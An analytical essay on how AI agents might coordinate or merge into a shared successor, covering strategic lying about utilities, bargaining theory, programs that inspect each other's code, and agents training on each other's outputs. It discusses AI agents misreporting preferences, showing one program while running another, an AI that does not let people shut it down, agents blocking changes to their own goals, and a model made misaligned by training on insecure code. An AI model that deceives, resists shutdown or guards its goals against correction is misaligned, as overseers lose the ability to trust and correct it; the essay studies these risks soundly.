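A successor that maximizes *wU* + (1 − *w*)*V* has one set of goals, but the original agents must first agree on *U*, *V* and *w*. Suppose agents A and B plan a successor that will divide 100 units of computing power between their projects. Each agent's true utility is the square root of the fraction its projects receive, so getting no units is worth 0 and getting all 100 is worth 1. If *w* is ½ and both agents report their utilities honestly, each gets 50 units, worth about 0.71.

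Now suppose A falsely reports that fewer than 90 units are worth 0 to it and that 90 or more are worth 1. Giving A 90 units then appears to be worth ½ × 1 + ½ × √0.1 ≈ 0.66, while giving B everything appears to be worth 0.5, so the successor gives A 90 units. If both agents tell this lie, the successor can satisfy only one of them. Assume it flips a coin and gives the loser the remaining 10 units.

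| Reports | A's true utility | B's true utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both honest | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Only A lies | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Only B lies | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Both lie | 0.63 on average | 0.63 on average |

Each agent does better by lying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both lie than if both are honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agents need a way to be honest with each other before a merger can remove their reasons to lie.

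The weight *w* gives them another reason to mislead each other. With honest utilities, A's share *x* satisfies

*x*/(100 − *x*) = (*w*/(1 − *w*))².

If A persuades B to accept a *w* of 0.6 by exaggerating how well it would do without the merger, A gets 69 units instead of 50.

*Lying in negotiations* argues that every bargaining rule based only on the two agents' utilities and on what happens without a deal is as vulnerable to lying as it could be. An agent that knows the other's utility can work out which false report would get it the best result the rule can produce.

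But a lie about utility can backfire, because the successor will keep acting on it. If the supply of computing power later fell to 80 units, the successor would give them all to B, since A had reported that fewer than 90 units were worthless to it. This discourages lying when the agents can't foresee the decisions their successor will face.

### What private information costs

Rules that give agents a reason to be honest use up some of the gains from trade, as they did for the two divisions trading a component. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer who each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other. In their main example, recast in dollars, each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Both could gain from a trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. Myerson and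 Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can achieve all of these trades if either side may walk away and no outsider subsidizes them. The proof covers any rules, including any number of rounds of talk, so faster communication would not change the result.

The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* gives an example in which the buyer will report every value honestly only if the procedure leaves the buyer with $16.67 on average, which is the entire average gain from trade. The seller needs the same amount, so honesty on both sides requires twice as much money as the trades produce.

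The best procedure without a subsidy allows a trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's. The buyer and seller can achieve this by each naming a price and, if the buyer's is higher, trading at the midpoint. A seller with a value of $30 then does best to ask for $45, and a buyer with a value of $50 does best to offer about $42, so they miss a deal worth $20. Overall, buyers and sellers miss seven in sixteen of the worthwhile trades, but because these are the least valuable ones, they lose about 16% of the possible gains.

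This result partly supports Dai's preference for merging, because agents that keep trading lose something on new deals, while agents that merge bargain only once, though over everything they own. The 16% figure is for the sale of a single object, so it doesn't carry over to a merger. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, finds that with several assets, the obstacle to efficient trade depends on who owns them and on whether they are substitutes or complements.

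The timing of the agreement matters too. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had earlier found efficient procedures that encourage honesty and need no subsidy, but that a party who already knows how much it values the outcome may expect to lose by taking part. Two developers could therefore try to bind their agents to such a procedure before giving them tasks, when neither agent knows how much it will value the outcome.

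### Programs that read each other

Software agents may be able to inspect each other's code instead of relying on reports. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analyzed a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. If both submit a program that cooperates when the two texts are identical and defects otherwise, each player gets 8 under the payoffs from the Amsterdam experiment. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 4, so neither gains by switching.

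The players don't need to trust or care about each other, or to meet again. Their goals stay separate, since each would still prefer the 12 it would get from defecting against a cooperator. Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs like these can support any achievable result that gives each player at least what it could get if the others did their best to hold its payoff down. Some of these results are very unequal, so the players still have to bargain over which programs to submit.

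Matching texts is also fragile, because one extra space would turn cooperation into defection. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) therefore proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If that probability is 5%, two such programs simulate each other about 20 levels deep on average. The program at the last level cooperates, and the program at each level above copies that choice. A program that always defects against this one gets 12 one time in twenty and 4 otherwise, an average of 4.4, compared with 8 for cooperating.

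DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extended the idea to private information. In their example, a country could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The country therefore refuses the inspection, and war can follow because the other side can't infer weakness from a refusal the way a buyer can infer that a car without a certificate is bad. Their solution is a program that reveals the information only to a program that will reveal its own and carry out the agreed deal. If the other side's program doesn't meet both conditions, the first program withholds the information and punishes the other side.

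Such programs can provably achieve every efficient result that leaves each player at least as well off as it would be if punished. This includes efficient trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out, because the players verify each other's values instead of paying for honest reports. A version that uses simulation is slightly exploitable. If it cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, a cheating player can gain up to about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

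These programs work only if the channel carries evidence of what the other agent will do as well as what it knows.

### Why code may not be enough

An agent can show one program and run another. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this as an obstacle, along with the risk that an agent's code will expose private information before the other side has disclosed anything. They suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment. The copies would read each other's full code and report only the resulting decisions, and the environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to leak anything else. No mediator would have to make decisions, but both sides would have to trust the environment.

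Even genuine code may reveal little. Large language models contain hundreds of billions of parameters, and Hadfield and Koh describe their workings as still largely mysterious. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. It also doubts that AIs will have explicit utility functions to merge. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that agents from different developers may not understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

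Dai's proposal avoids part of this problem, because both agents could watch their successor being built instead of inspecting each other. But if the successor is a trained network, they could confirm the data and training procedure and still not know what goals the training produced. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model to write code with security flaws. The model also began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as recommending an assassin to a user with marital problems.

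Two AIs may also have restrictions that they can't combine in a shared successor. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't.

### When learning from each other changes goals

AI agents could also change each other's goals directly. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* argues that people need prices and contracts because they can't share the contents of their minds. AIs could copy each other's weights and merge, so they might not stay separate enough to need trade.

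Commenters on that essay object that two copies that update their weights separately may become incompatible, and that each still needs information about its own job. One commenter asks how an AI could use another's weights while ensuring that the result still serves its own interests. An agent can check a statement it hears against what it already believes, but installing another agent's weights changes the network it would use to check. The sender could include a preference for its own projects in the same update as a useful skill.

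Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior much more broadly. If agents train on each other's messages, communication could have similar effects, which would count against the claim that agents' goals are fixed. But the researchers chose the training data in that study, and the change didn't bring the model's goals closer to another agent's.

Exchanges between two agents would make their goals converge if training after each exchange moved the agents toward each other. Suppose agent A devotes all its effort to a project and agent B devotes none, and each round of training moves both a tenth of the way toward the other. The gap shrinks by a fifth each time, so after 20 exchanges both devote about half their effort to the project. The agents have come to share a goal without bargaining or inspecting each other's code.

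If A can block changes to its own goals, B's goals still move toward A's. After 20 exchanges, B devotes 88% of its effort to the project and A devotes 100%. Each agent best serves its original goals by influencing the other without changing itself. Hadfield and Koh mention an exception, in which an agent chooses new preferences because its future self will then better serve its present preferences. A developer that controls both agents can make them learn from each other equally. If the agents have different owners, each owner has a reason to block changes to its own agent unless it can verify that the other agent is changing too.
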